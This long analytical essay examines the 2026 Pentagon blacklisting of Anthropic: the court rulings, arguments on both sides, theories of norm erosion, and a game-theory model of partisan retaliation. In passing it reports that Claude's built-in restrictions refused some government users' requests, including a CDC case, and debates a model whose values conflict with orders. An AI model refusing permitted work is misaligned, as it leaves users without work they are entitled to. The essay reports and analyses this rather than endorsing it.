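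The department's remaining claim was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust arose largely from the company's public criticism. The strongest evidence is Michael's memo, because it was the internal document that was supposed to justify the designation, whereas officials often write on social media for effect. In the memo, Michael described how a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become a threat. Among the causes he listed were Anthropic's use of the talks for its own public relations and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

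The government answered that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused the clause without public comment. It pointed out that Anthropic had promoted AI safety for years and that the department acted only after the refusal. This is a good argument, and Lin's reply to it is only partly convincing. She noted that the department now said it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, and inferred that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the terms. But Hegseth had offered Anthropic that way to avoid it on February 24, and Michael was still pursuing a deal on March 4. Her other point is harder to answer. The department had worked under the same restrictions for two years without recording any supply chain concern, and Hegseth first raised the designation after the dispute had reached the press.

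Lin held that, under the statute, a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. She also found that the department had broken its own procedures. Its regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss milder measures.

Lin ruled that the government had violated due process by acting against Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond. She wrote that if the government had asked, Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that the company had access to installed models. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which required the Pentagon to give the company Hesai notice before labeling it a "Chinese military company".

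The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, but they asked Lin to assume that he had not meant what he wrote. She declined, because the post came from the secretary himself, announced a final decision and required companies to comply at once. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government pointed to the company's growth that spring, but the injunction was already in force by then, so the growth is weak evidence of what the ban would have done.

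Anthropic lost some of its claims. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his authority. She dismissed all claims against four defendants that had done nothing relevant, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration. She also ruled for five departments and agencies, including Commerce and NASA, on a narrower claim about unauthorized agency sanctions, because the record did not show that they had made final decisions. She repeated that the Pentagon is "free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

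### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was reviewing only the § 4713 exclusion. On April 8, three judges unanimously refused to suspend it while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's choice of AI during the war with Iran. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News, though the judges had not yet decided whether the exclusion was lawful.

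After April 8, Anthropic was therefore shut out of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts under § 4713, while Lin's injunction protected its business with other agencies. The Pentagon reviewed the exclusion and reaffirmed it on June 3, and Anthropic filed another petition challenging that decision (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him.

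Katsas held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers. He wrote that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. In his view, this left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. He concluded that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, and that Hegseth had stayed within his legal authority.

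Lin had looked at two similar incidents and found little cause for concern in them. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation to a software vendor. The company took no action, and Amodei told the department before the blacklisting that he had no objection to that use. These details make sabotage seem far-fetched, but they do less to address Katsas's narrower concern that a model can fail a user without anyone at the company intending harm.

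Katsas rejected the due process claim because the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. The majority accepted that the department could act first under the statute's exception for urgent cases.

On the First Amendment, he held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more AI regulation. That holding addresses only part of the retaliation claim as Lin understood it. She had found that the government was punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing the government's position on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which is a separate issue from the company's general support for regulation.

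Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had strongly criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May. Her colleagues Katsas and Rao stressed the unpredictability of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". That description fits every major developer's AI, so it supports caution about AI in weapons systems more than it supports excluding one company.

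The two rulings are compatible in how they interpret the statutes, since a company might be a risky "person" without being an "adversary". They are much harder to reconcile on motive. Both courts examined decisions that Hegseth made on the same day and in the same dispute, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether speech had caused those decisions. This is partly because Lin judged the presidential ban, the contractor boycott and the designation together, while Katsas reviewed a narrower measure that a contract dispute could more plausibly explain.

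On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own discussions showed that it had other threats in mind. The petition was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

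### The case for the government

The best argument for the Pentagon is that a commander has to know in advance whether a tool will work. If the supplier reserves the right to approve some lawful uses, the commander must guess how the supplier will read the contract in a situation that neither side foresaw. This argument does not require anyone at Anthropic to be a saboteur. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the commander's uncertainty. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit.

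As an example, Michael said that at a December 4 meeting Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may well have meant this as flexibility, but to an officer under attack it would mean asking a company for permission to respond.

The way developers make AI models strengthens the worry. Anthropic trains Claude on a written "constitution" of principles, and the D.C. Circuit's opinion quotes Amodei saying that this gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". A customer told that a product has values can reasonably ask what it will do when those values conflict with an order. Testing before deployment helps, but testers can't reproduce every wartime situation. Ending the direct contract would not fully solve the problem either, because other contractors had built Claude into products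 they sold to the Pentagon.

There is also a democratic argument against letting a company set these limits, because voters can remove a president and members of Congress but not Amodei. If autonomous weapons or mass surveillance are too dangerous, Congress can outlaw them for every supplier at once. A company that forbids them in its terms of service decides a public question privately, and its decision has more force when few companies can make a comparable product. Claude was the only model running in classified systems in February, so the Pentagon could not replace it immediately. People who admire Anthropic's two limits might feel differently about a vendor that refused to let its software help defend an ally.

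These arguments justify demanding the clause and ending the contract when Anthropic refused it. They probably also justify keeping Claude out of subcontractors' work on military systems, which is roughly what § 4713 allows.

But "veto" overstates what Anthropic had. If the government had broken its two limits, Anthropic could have sued for breach of contract, but it could not have switched Claude off. When a supplier declines to sell for some purposes, the government can still buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said he could do so. Every major developer also trains its models to refuse some requests, so concern about built-in values is a reason to test every developer's models. And nothing in the argument justifies making the Treasury stop using Claude, or barring a company that makes boots for the army from using it to answer customers' emails.

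### How far the motive was partisan

The dispute seems to have begun as a disagreement over a contract. Anthropic's views on AI safety were well known when the Trump administration gave it the $200 million agreement. The department changed its demand in the months before the break, while the company's politics stayed the same. Hegseth's ultimatum also would have let Anthropic keep its business by signing, whatever its politics. An administration determined to punish the company for its allies would have had no reason to make that offer.

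Some facts that weaken the government's security case weaken the partisan explanation just as much. Michael's email of March 4 suggests that he did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur and that he still wanted the company as a supplier. The later discussions between the White House and Anthropic about using its Mythos model also suggest that the government still wanted Anthropic as a supplier. Officials who want a deal may harm a company to get better terms. Using a security power this way is an abuse, but it need not be partisan.

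The evidence of punishment for speech is stronger. It includes the passages in Michael's memo about the press, the timing of the announcement one day after Amodei's public refusal, and measures that reached far beyond the military. At the summer hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

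Evidence about party politics comes mainly from the posts. Trump twice called the company "radical left", and Hegseth promised a "more patriotic" replacement. These remarks concern Anthropic's political identity, which had no bearing on whether Claude would work in a military operation. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei wrote that the department disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, because it supported AI regulation and because it had kept to its limits. He was an angry party to the dispute, so the memo is mostly evidence of what Anthropic believed.

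A comparison with other developers could help separate these motives. Hours after the break, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that included what the parties called a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater". If he was right, OpenAI had accepted the terms that Anthropic refused, which would be an innocent reason for the Pentagon to treat the two companies differently. If OpenAI had obtained real limits on the same uses, it would be hard to believe that the Pentagon's real objection was to Anthropic's limits.

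If a developer with close ties to Trump had refused the same clause, it would quite possibly have lost its Pentagon contract. It is much less likely that Trump would have called it radical and left-wing, banned it from the whole government within a day and threatened it with criminal consequences, or that Hegseth would have told every military contractor to shun it.

The first premise therefore holds for part of what the government did. The government-wide ban and the contractor boycott fit the definition of partisan punishment because they used executive tools to hurt a company for its political speech and went well beyond any military need. The narrower claim, that Anthropic suffered because officials linked it with the other party, is plausible but unproven. The exclusion from Pentagon contracts is the weakest example, because an official acting in good faith could have imposed it solely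 because of the refusal.

### What officials may still do

Lin's ruling forbids the most sweeping measures unless a higher court reverses it. Under it, a president can't use a social media post to expel a critic from all federal work in retaliation for its speech, and a secretary can't order contractors to boycott a company without authority from Congress. However, her decision does not bind other judges, and the government's appeal of her original injunction was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

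The D.C. Circuit's ruling has a wider reach because that court hears all challenges under § 4713. Its reading of the law will apply to every future exclusion under that section, by any agency head of either party. An agency may now treat a vendor's refusal of an important contract term as part of the evidence that its product is a security risk. If the matter is urgent, the agency can exclude the vendor first and hear its objections later. CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, called the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned of uncertainty for contractors.

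An official who wanted to punish a vendor for its politics could learn from both rulings. Hegseth and Trump caused much of their own legal trouble by posting about their decision before there was a memo on the vendor's reliability. A more disciplined administration could write the memo first, limit the exclusion to the agency's own contracts, and leave a judge with far less evidence of its motive.

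## How norms of political restraint wear away

The second premise holds that acts like the blacklisting weaken forbearance and make similar acts easier to justify or expect. By this reasoning, the blacklisting could change how later governments behave even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal. The premise assumes that officials used to hold back and that something besides the law restrained them. If only the law did, courts could restore that restraint by enforcing the law. Scholars call such an unwritten restraint a norm. They disagree about how norms fail, and sometimes about whether a particular norm existed.

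### Norms, laws and habits

In *How Constitutional Norms Break Down*, Chafetz and Pozen (2018) use the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of a norm. A norm exists when most members of a group behave in a certain way, most expect others to approve of that behavior or disapprove of departures from it, and this expectation helps sustain the behavior. Constitutional norms are those that guide how senior officials use their discretion. The standard American example is the two-term presidency. No president before Franklin Roosevelt served more than two terms, although no law prevented it.

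A norm differs from a habit in that people expect disapproval if they break it. If cabinets had always met on Tuesdays out of habit, a president who moved the meeting to Thursday would not have to explain the change. A president who breaks a norm usually offers an explanation, even if it is only that the norm does not apply this time.

Norms differ from law mostly in how people settle disputes about them. Tamir (2021), in *Constitutional Norm Entrepreneuring*, starts from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's point that a mature legal system has rules for identifying and changing its rules and for deciding whether someone has broken one. Norms largely lack such rules. Nobody has the authority to rule on whether Hegseth broke a norm, as Judge Lin could on whether he broke the law. Whittington (2021), a political scientist at Princeton, doubts that scholars even have very good tools for identifying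 norms.

### Forbearance and hardball

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt brought norms into public debate with their book *How Democracies Die* (2018). They give most weight to forbearance and mutual toleration. Mutual toleration means that parties accept each other as legitimate rivals with an equal right to compete and govern. In a newspaper article that Tamir quotes, they call such norms "the soft guardrails of democracy".

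Forbearance depends on toleration. A party may leave some powers unused if it expects its rivals to govern badly, but it will think restraint irresponsible if it expects them to ruin the country. Anthropic was not running for office, so this reasoning extends to it only if officials saw the company as part of the opposing camp. Trump's "radical left" label suggests that he did. Hegseth tried until the last day to keep Anthropic as a supplier, which suggests that the Pentagon saw it mainly as a difficult vendor.

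In *Constitutional Hardball* (2004), the law professor Mark Tushnet uses the title phrase for what happens when forbearance fails. It refers to moves that are defensible under standard legal doctrine, sometimes only barely, but that clash with settled understandings of how government works. He says that control of the national government as a whole is at stake. His examples include the impeachment of Bill Clinton and the Democratic filibusters of George W. Bush's judicial nominees.

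The blacklisting fits this description poorly. Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic was hardly defensible, since the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized it. The exclusion from Pentagon contracts was defensible enough to persuade two appeals judges, but control of the national government did not depend on it. Fishkin and Pozen (2018), in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, use a broader definition that covers any political maneuver that violates or strains a constitutional convention for partisan ends. The exclusion could qualify, but only if such a convention existed and the motive was partisan. A partisan motive is least apparent in the exclusion, which has survived in court, and most apparent in the least lawful parts of the blacklisting.

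### Open breach and quiet revision

Chafetz and Pozen describe three ways a norm can change. Officials can destroy it by openly flouting it, as Franklin Roosevelt did with the two-term limit when he sought third and fourth terms. They can decompose it by reinterpreting it or making small exceptions while claiming to comply, until little of the restraint remains. Or lawmakers can replace it with a binding rule, as happened when the Twenty-Second Amendment later made the two-term limit law.

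Decomposition is much more common than destruction, and the Senate filibuster is an example. Senators once treated the filibuster as a last resort. As minority parties became better organized and found it more useful, a series of decisions shifted the line between acceptable and excessive use. By the early 2000s filibusters were routine, although senators of both parties still condemned "excessive" use. The presidential two-term norm had also become unclear before Franklin Roosevelt broke it, because people disagreed about whether nonconsecutive and partial terms counted.

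Officials can revise a norm by changing what it forbids, whom it covers, or when an emergency overrides it. A norm against blacklisting political critics is vulnerable to all three. Officials can say that a company's limits on the use of its product are contract terms and not political speech, which is roughly how Judge Katsas saw Anthropic's refusal. They can argue that AI developers are unlike ordinary suppliers because nobody fully understands their products. They can also cite wartime urgency as grounds for an exception. Because each of these arguments may be right in a given case, this kind of erosion is hard to see while it is happening.

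Chafetz and Pozen conclude that people who value a norm may have more to fear from subtle revisions than from spectacular breaches, because spectacular breaches attract attention and provoke resistance. In 2018 they pointed to the lawsuits, journalism and donations that Trump's early conduct had set off. They add that the argument holds only where elections, courts and the press work reasonably well, and that open violations can still succeed if officials repeat them often enough.

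The Anthropic case is consistent with this view. Trump's and Hegseth's posts of February 27 were a loud breach, and within a month a judge had blocked the measures they announced. Hegseth's exclusion under § 4713, which came with a memo, written findings and a claim to be following the statute, is still in force. One case cannot settle the question, though, since the exclusion may have lasted because it was more lawful and not because it was quieter.

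The effect of breaking a norm also depends on the attitude of the person who breaks it. Postema's *Constitutional Norms* distinguishes people who depart from a norm without challenging it, those who challenge it in order to reform or replace it, and those who set out to wreck it or the system around it. The government's lawyers said that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, and they never claimed a right to punish critics. People who take that position still accept the norm, or at least want judges to think they do, and their opponents can later hold them to it.

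A breach can leave a restraint stronger than before if it provokes lawmakers into writing the restraint into law. Representative Liccardo's proposed amendment to the Defense Production Act would do this for one kind of retaliation against technology companies. Whether a breach weakens a restraint therefore depends partly on whether and how anyone responds.

### How one clash settles the next

In *Constitutional Showdowns*, Posner and Vermeule (2008) offer an explanation that depends less on a sense of obligation. They define a constitutional showdown as a disagreement between branches of government over their constitutional powers that ends when one branch gives way, at least partly, creating a precedent.

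Suppose Congress wants to end a war, the president wants to continue it, and each claims the right to decide. Neither knows which of them the public would support if the dispute paralyzed the government. Each tests public opinion with statements and small steps, and eventually one backs down. The winner gets its way on this war and gains presumptive authority over the next one, because the loser expects to lose again and people give weight to precedent.

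On this account, behavior matters more than official positions. Presidents often let advisers testify to Congress while denying that Congress can compel them. If the president has a believable reason of their own for allowing the testimony, giving way need not set a precedent. Posner and Vermeule call this ambiguous acquiescence. It stops being ambiguous when presidents give way repeatedly and to their own disadvantage. Courts have never held that presidents may ignore the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law meant to limit military action without Congress's consent, but they have dismissed so many lawsuits on procedural grounds that presidents can ignore the law in practice.

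The blacklisting began as a dispute between the executive branch and a company, and much of it concerned powers that Congress had granted by statute, so it was not a constitutional showdown in this strict sense. Posner and Vermeule would call a fight between the president and the courts over such powers a legal showdown, but their reasoning still helps to show who gave way. The administration left Lin's injunction in force while it appealed, so it yielded on the government-wide ban without admitting it was wrong. The D.C. Circuit yielded to the Pentagon on the choice of military suppliers. Congress has not yet clearly yielded. If the new Congress holds hearings and then leaves § 4713 unchanged, later presidents could reasonably treat its inaction as consent, especially after a second or third exclusion.

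### Legal, political and practical precedents

"Precedent" can mean several things here, and they lead to different predictions when courts strike down part of an act and uphold the rest.

The legal precedents here favor narrow exclusions over sweeping bans. The D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713 makes narrow exclusions easier to defend, and Judge Lin struck down a sweeping ban. Both rulings could still change on appeal.

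A political precedent is an act that later politicians cite or copy. After the Civil War, the Republican Congress cut the number of Supreme Court seats to deny Andrew Johnson appointments, then raised it again once Ulysses Grant took office. Franklin Roosevelt could point to those changes some 70 years later when he tried to add justices to the Court. His plan failed, and Posner and Vermeule consider that failure a precedent against trying again. Whether a political precedent invites or discourages imitation therefore depends on how people remember the outcome.

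That makes a split result hard to interpret. In a 2023 interview in Wake Up To Politics' *Playing Constitutional Hardball*, Tushnet said that politicians try many wild ideas and that only those with "real purchase" need concern the constitutional system. He did not count the attempts to overturn the 2020 election as hardball, because they had failed. The government-wide ban on Anthropic should matter little by that standard, but agencies began dropping Claude within hours, and the ban was in effect for almost a month. An act that fails as policy can also leave the other side with a grievance, and a politician who wants revenge can cite a defeated ban as easily as a successful one. Predictions from this kind of precedent are the least certain of the three.

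A practical precedent consists of what an act leaves behind, such as forms, experienced staff and legal memos, which make the act easier to repeat. Posner and Vermeule note that relying on precedent reduces the effort of making a decision, and that past settlements tend to become routines and habits. The Pentagon now has a risk memo, a formal determination, a later decision reaffirming it, and legal arguments that won an appeal. The next official who wants to exclude an American AI developer can start from those documents. The government-wide ban left less to copy because Trump announced it without comparable paperwork, although agencies learned how quickly they can remove a vendor's product.

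Each administration inherits practical precedents from the last, and officials need no partisan motive to use them. The legal and practical precedents both suggest that narrow, well-documented exclusions of American companies have become easier. Whether sweeping partisan bans have also become easier depends almost entirely on political precedent, for which the evidence is weakest. The premise is therefore better supported for security exclusions in general than for partisan punishment.

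### Do both parties play equally hard?

Fishkin and Pozen argue that Republican officeholders have played hardball more often and more intensely than Democrats since at least the mid-1990s. If they are right, the two parties have not worn down their shared restraint equally. In 2016 Senate Republicans refused to hold a hearing for Merrick Garland, Barack Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court, and Obama did not try to install him without the Senate's consent. When Democrats then filibustered Neil Gorsuch, Trump's nominee for the same seat, Republicans abolished the filibuster for Supreme Court nominations.

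They attribute the gap to differences in the parties' coalitions, outside institutions and beliefs. For example, a party hostile to much of the federal government has less to lose from a shutdown. They expected Democrats to become more aggressive in response to Trump but to remain less aggressive than Republicans.

Bernstein (2018), in *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much*, agrees that Republicans have played more hardball over time but doubts that Democrats have played less. He argues that if congressional Republicans caused the shutdowns under Clinton and Obama by rejecting the president's terms, then congressional Democrats caused nine shutdowns under Ronald Reagan and George H.W. Bush, including the one in 1981. He also cites Obama's use of executive power to protect undocumented immigrants brought to the country as children, and his administration's departures from the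 text of its own health care law.

Bernstein's best point is that there is no obvious way to weigh one breach of a norm against another. Democrats blocked a vote on Miguel Estrada, a Bush nominee to an appeals court, years before Republicans blocked Merrick Garland's nomination to the Supreme Court. The Garland case involved a more important court, but the Estrada case came first and may have weakened the norm that could have protected Garland.

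Fishkin and Pozen, in *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball*, reply that hardball can be reciprocal without being symmetrical. Both sides took part in the shutdown that began in December 2018, but Trump had said in advance that he would be "proud" to shut down the government. House Democrats repeatedly passed bills to reopen it without new demands, while Trump insisted on $5.7 billion for a border wall. Evidence like this can show who was trying to change the existing arrangement. Shugerman (2019), in *Hardball vs. Beanball*, thinks they understate the difference between the parties and proposes the term "beanball" for especially antidemocratic tactics meant to knock an opponent out of political competition.

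The reply refutes the idea that nobody can ever assign responsibility for a particular clash. It is less convincing about the overall tally, because that depends on which episodes a scholar counts and when the count begins. Fishkin and Pozen also accept that the pattern may be cyclical, with the party that feels it lost earlier fights using more aggressive tactics in later ones.

A lasting asymmetry between the parties would make an equal Democratic response toward AI companies less likely, which would weaken the third premise. The norm could still erode, because one party can wear it down by itself. If the pattern is cyclical, the exchanges of 2018 are weak evidence of what a Democratic president would do in 2029.

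### Are these norms worth defending?

People usually notice that a norm is eroding when they dislike the change. Chafetz and Pozen observe that politicians describe their own moves as consistent with past practice and their opponents' as unprecedented, and that both descriptions can be plausible because each side chooses which history to cite. Anthropic benefits if people see the blacklisting as a break with tradition, while the Pentagon benefits if they see it as ordinary purchasing. Politics can also affect scholars' judgments. Bernstein noted that most of the analysts Fishkin and Pozen cite for a "rough consensus" on Republican hardball lean left, and Fishkin and Pozen had themselves acknowledged that their political position might affect which examples they noticed.

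This is a good reason to distrust individual claims, but it does not show that all of them are false. The most credible objections come from people who object against their own interest, as the ACLU did when it represented the NRA. Criticism of the ban on Anthropic from a Republican, or of New York's pressure on the NRA's insurers from a Democrat, is better evidence of a shared norm than criticism from any number of Anthropic's allies.

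A more fundamental objection is that some norms should be abandoned. American constitutional norms have at times helped entrench white supremacy. Chafetz and Pozen quote the political theorist Corey Robin, who calls democracy "a permanent project of norm erosion". *A Theory of Constitutional Norms* mentions the related complaint that scholars of norms put stability ahead of democracy.

The objection is especially strong for AI. If advanced models become dangerous, the government may have to take unprecedented action against American companies, including barring an unsafe developer from federal work. A norm that shielded domestic suppliers from exclusion would then be harmful, and officials would be right to break it. The norm that deserves protection is the narrower one that the government should not use such powers against a company because of its politics. Someone could welcome the D.C.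 Circuit's ruling as a useful addition to the government's powers and still object strongly to Trump's ban.

### Was there a norm against blacklisting American companies?

Fishkin and Pozen set out a formal test for a constitutional convention. It must concern the behavior of government at home and arise without a central author. Officials must follow it regularly and from a sense of obligation. Courts do not directly enforce it, so the penalties for breaking it come from politics and perhaps from conscience.

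Regular behavior is the easiest part of a norm to support here, since the best-known targets of comparable measures had foreign ties. But the public record is thin, and a power can go unused because nobody has had a reason to use it. Other evidence weighs against a broad tradition of restraint. Local officials punished contractors for their politics in the O'Hare case, and Justice Scalia wrote in his 1996 dissent that refusing to reward one's opponents was an American political tradition as old as the republic.

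The requirement that courts do not enforce the restraint is harder to meet. Since 1996 the First Amendment has protected existing contractors from retaliation for political speech, so an official who left a critic's contract alone may have been obeying the law. A norm could have added restraint only where the law left officials free to act, for instance to refuse a first-time bidder whose founder supported the other party, or to treat an American vendor's stubbornness as a security risk.

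Records from before 2026 could show whether officials felt obliged to hold back in such cases. The most useful would concern an official who had a political grievance against an American supplier and a lawful way to exclude it, but declined to do so. It would be evidence of a norm if the official wrote in emails that the government does not treat companies that way, but not if the official wrote that the department would lose in court or that no replacement was available. Testimony from procurement lawyers who served under both parties would also help, particularly if they had refused similar requests from their own side.

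Reactions to the blacklisting are weaker evidence, because people may have started appealing to the norm only when it helped their case. Criticism from Republicans who had something to lose, made before any judge had ruled, would be stronger evidence than later criticism.

Federal officials probably seldom used security powers against American suppliers, but nobody has shown that they felt obliged to hold back. If they held back only out of habit, there was little norm of forbearance for the blacklisting to weaken. The blacklisting could still serve as a precedent, since a later official can copy the Pentagon's memo whether or not writing it broke a norm.

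## When one party's use of a power invites the other's

According to the third premise, the other party, once in office, will answer partisan punishment by using the same powers as widely or more so. Some political feuds have gone this way, but a party that expects retaliation also has a reason not to start, and fear of retaliation can leave a power unused for decades. A simple game-theory model helps show when that fear is enough to keep a party from using the power first.

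### A game with two parties and one tool

Two parties compete for the presidency every four years. The winner can use an executive tool against companies tied to its rival. When the party in office uses the tool for one term, it gains g and its rival loses l. The gain might come from frightening the rival's donors or pleasing the party's own supporters. Each party expects to hold office in any later term with probability p, whatever happened before. Each also values the future less than the present, so it multiplies the value of the next term by δ (a number between 0 and 1), the value of the term after that by δ², and so on.

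Suppose both parties hold back until one of them uses the tool, and then neither ever holds back again. This is a harsh assumption, but it makes the threat of retaliation as lasting as possible.

If both parties hold back forever, neither gains or loses anything. A party that uses the tool today gains g at once. In each later term it has a chance p of being in office and gaining g again, and a chance 1−p of being out of office and losing l. Its expected loss per later term is therefore (1−p)l − pg. Adding up all the later terms means multiplying that loss by δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which comes to δ/(1−δ). Restraint pays when today's gain is no larger than the total:

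g ≤ δ/(1−δ) × [(1−p)l − pg]

Suppose g is 1 and l is 3, so a party loses three times as much when the other party uses the tool against it as it gains from using the tool itself.

| Chance of holding office in a later term (p) | Expected loss per later term once restraint ends | Lowest δ at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0 | None |

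A party with an even chance of winning each election holds back if it values the next term at least half as much as this one, or each year at about 84 percent of the year before. That doesn't take unusual patience. A party that expects to win 70 percent of the time needs to value each year at about 96 percent of the year before. At 75 percent, no amount of patience is enough. The party expects to use the tool in three terms out of four and to have it used against it in the fourth. The one loss cancels the three gains, so nothing offsets the gain from using the tool now.

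### Parties that expect to keep power

Restraint lasts only if both parties hold back, so it depends on the party more likely to win elections. If one party expects to win 70 percent of the time, its rival expects to win 30 percent and would hold back even if it were quite shortsighted. The rival's caution is not enough to preserve restraint, because the stronger party can use the power first. Restraint is easiest to sustain when both parties are equally likely to win.

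These probabilities are politicians' beliefs, which are often wrong. If both parties were convinced that they would win three-quarters of future elections, neither would see a reason to hold back. By the same logic, the Democratic victories in November 2026 should make Republicans somewhat more careful, since they are a reminder that the presidency can change hands too.

The ratio of l to g matters as much as the odds. If being punished hurt a party only as much as punishing helped it, restraint would not be worthwhile even with a 50 percent chance of winning. l may be larger than g, because a blacklisting can wreck a company and frighten its allies, while the officials who order it may get little more than a few days of favorable headlines. But most of the harm falls on the company. The Democratic Party would probably feel little of the billions in lost revenue that Anthropic expected. A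 party suffers only to the extent that the company gives it money, votes or useful support. If those ties are weak, l could easily be smaller than 3, and fear of retaliation would do little to restrain anyone.

The game also treats a party and its president as a single player. *The Weight of Precedent* (Goldstein and Schumock 2024) models them separately, because a party expects to outlast any president and can be more patient. In that model, the party can discipline a president who breaks a norm by withholding its cooperation, for example on fundraising or the president's agenda. This threat deters the president only if the party is willing to accept the consequences of damaging him. Trump cannot be elected again, so he has little personal reason to worry about what a Democratic president might do in 2030. Any restraint the game predicts for Republicans therefore has to come from other Republicans.

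Goldstein and Schumock then add a second party. If each party expects the other to tolerate a president who breaks the norm, both have more reason to break it immediately and benefit first. A party that expects its rival's president to respect the norm finds it easier to discipline its own. The opposition's promises of restraint could therefore matter even before it takes office. House Democrat Sam Liccardo's proposed limit on Pentagon retaliation is a small signal of this kind, though no member of Congress can bind a future president.

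The history of the two-term presidency also suggests that one use of a power need not end restraint for good. Ulysses Grant sought a third term, and Theodore Roosevelt ran for one in 1912 after failing to win the Republican nomination. Both attempts failed, and the tradition survived until 1940. Goldstein and Schumock therefore distinguish an attempt to break a norm from a successful violation. The blocked government-wide ban on Anthropic may prove closer to a failed attempt.

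### The cost that neither party counts

So far g and l include only what the parties gain and lose through their fights over companies. Suppose each use of the tool also makes AI oversight less reliable. This harm falls on everyone, whichever party caused it, and much of it may arrive years later. Like a factory owner whose smoke drifts over the next town, a party weighing g against l has little reason to count this harm.

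Counting even a modest shared harm would change the result. Without it, the party that expects to win 75 percent of the time would not hold back, however patient it was. If that party counted a shared harm of 0.5 for every use of the tool by either side, its net gain today would fall to 0.5, and its expected loss per later term would rise from zero to 0.5. It would then hold back whenever δ was at least 0.5, which is also the threshold for a party with even chances that ignores the shared harm.

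Because parties ignore this cost, they could settle into a pattern of mutual punishment that suits the stronger one and leaves the public worse off. But two parties that care nothing about AI safety might also leave AI overseers alone because each fears what the other would do with the same powers.

### Fear of revenge as a safeguard

Political scientists have studied this protective side of retaliation in election law. In *Democracy by Deterrence*, Helmke, Kroeger and Paine (2021) argue that parties sometimes pass up legal chances to tilt elections in their own favor out of "fear of revenge" (University of Rochester, *Why don’t all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?*).

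In the model by Helmke and colleagues, the law limits how far each party can bend the rules, so both can judge how badly they could suffer if restraint broke down. When the limits are similar, each party can credibly threaten to punish the other. When one party can bend the rules much further and has much less to fear from the other doing the same, it stops worrying about retaliation. The researchers think this happened with American elections. The law does not let a legislature explicitly target voters for their party affiliation, but it allows district maps that weaken the influence of urban voters, who are mostly Democrats. As social groups sorted themselves into parties, rules that looked neutral came to favor one side.

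The powers over AI vendors could become lopsided in a similar way. Officials of either party can exclude a vendor from contracts, but this hurts only companies that sell to the government. If one party's allies among AI developers depended on federal contracts and the other's sold mostly to consumers, exclusions would hurt the first party's allies more. A party with no allies among the developers would lose nothing if the other party retaliated this way.

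A party can also restrain itself only partly. In *A Theory of Political Compromise*, Dixit, Grossman and Gul model two parties that divide a fixed amount of benefits in every period. The party in power could take everything, but it may leave its rival a share because it expects similar treatment when it loses. How much it takes depends on its current strength and on whether it has been stronger at any point since it last came to power. On this view, a party can exploit its position somewhat without causing the compromise to collapse, and a president might slightly favor friendly vendors for years without ever blacklisting a hostile one.

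The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), warns reformers that requiring a supermajority for important decisions, which is meant to encourage compromise, can reduce it. One plausible reason is that a party with strong legal protection out of office has less to fear from losing. In the simpler game, the thresholds depend only on the ratio of g to l, so a law that halved both would leave the thresholds unchanged, though it would halve the damage if restraint failed. A law that compensated companies afterward but let officials keep the political benefits would reduce l more than g, which would help the victims but make a first strike slightly more tempting.

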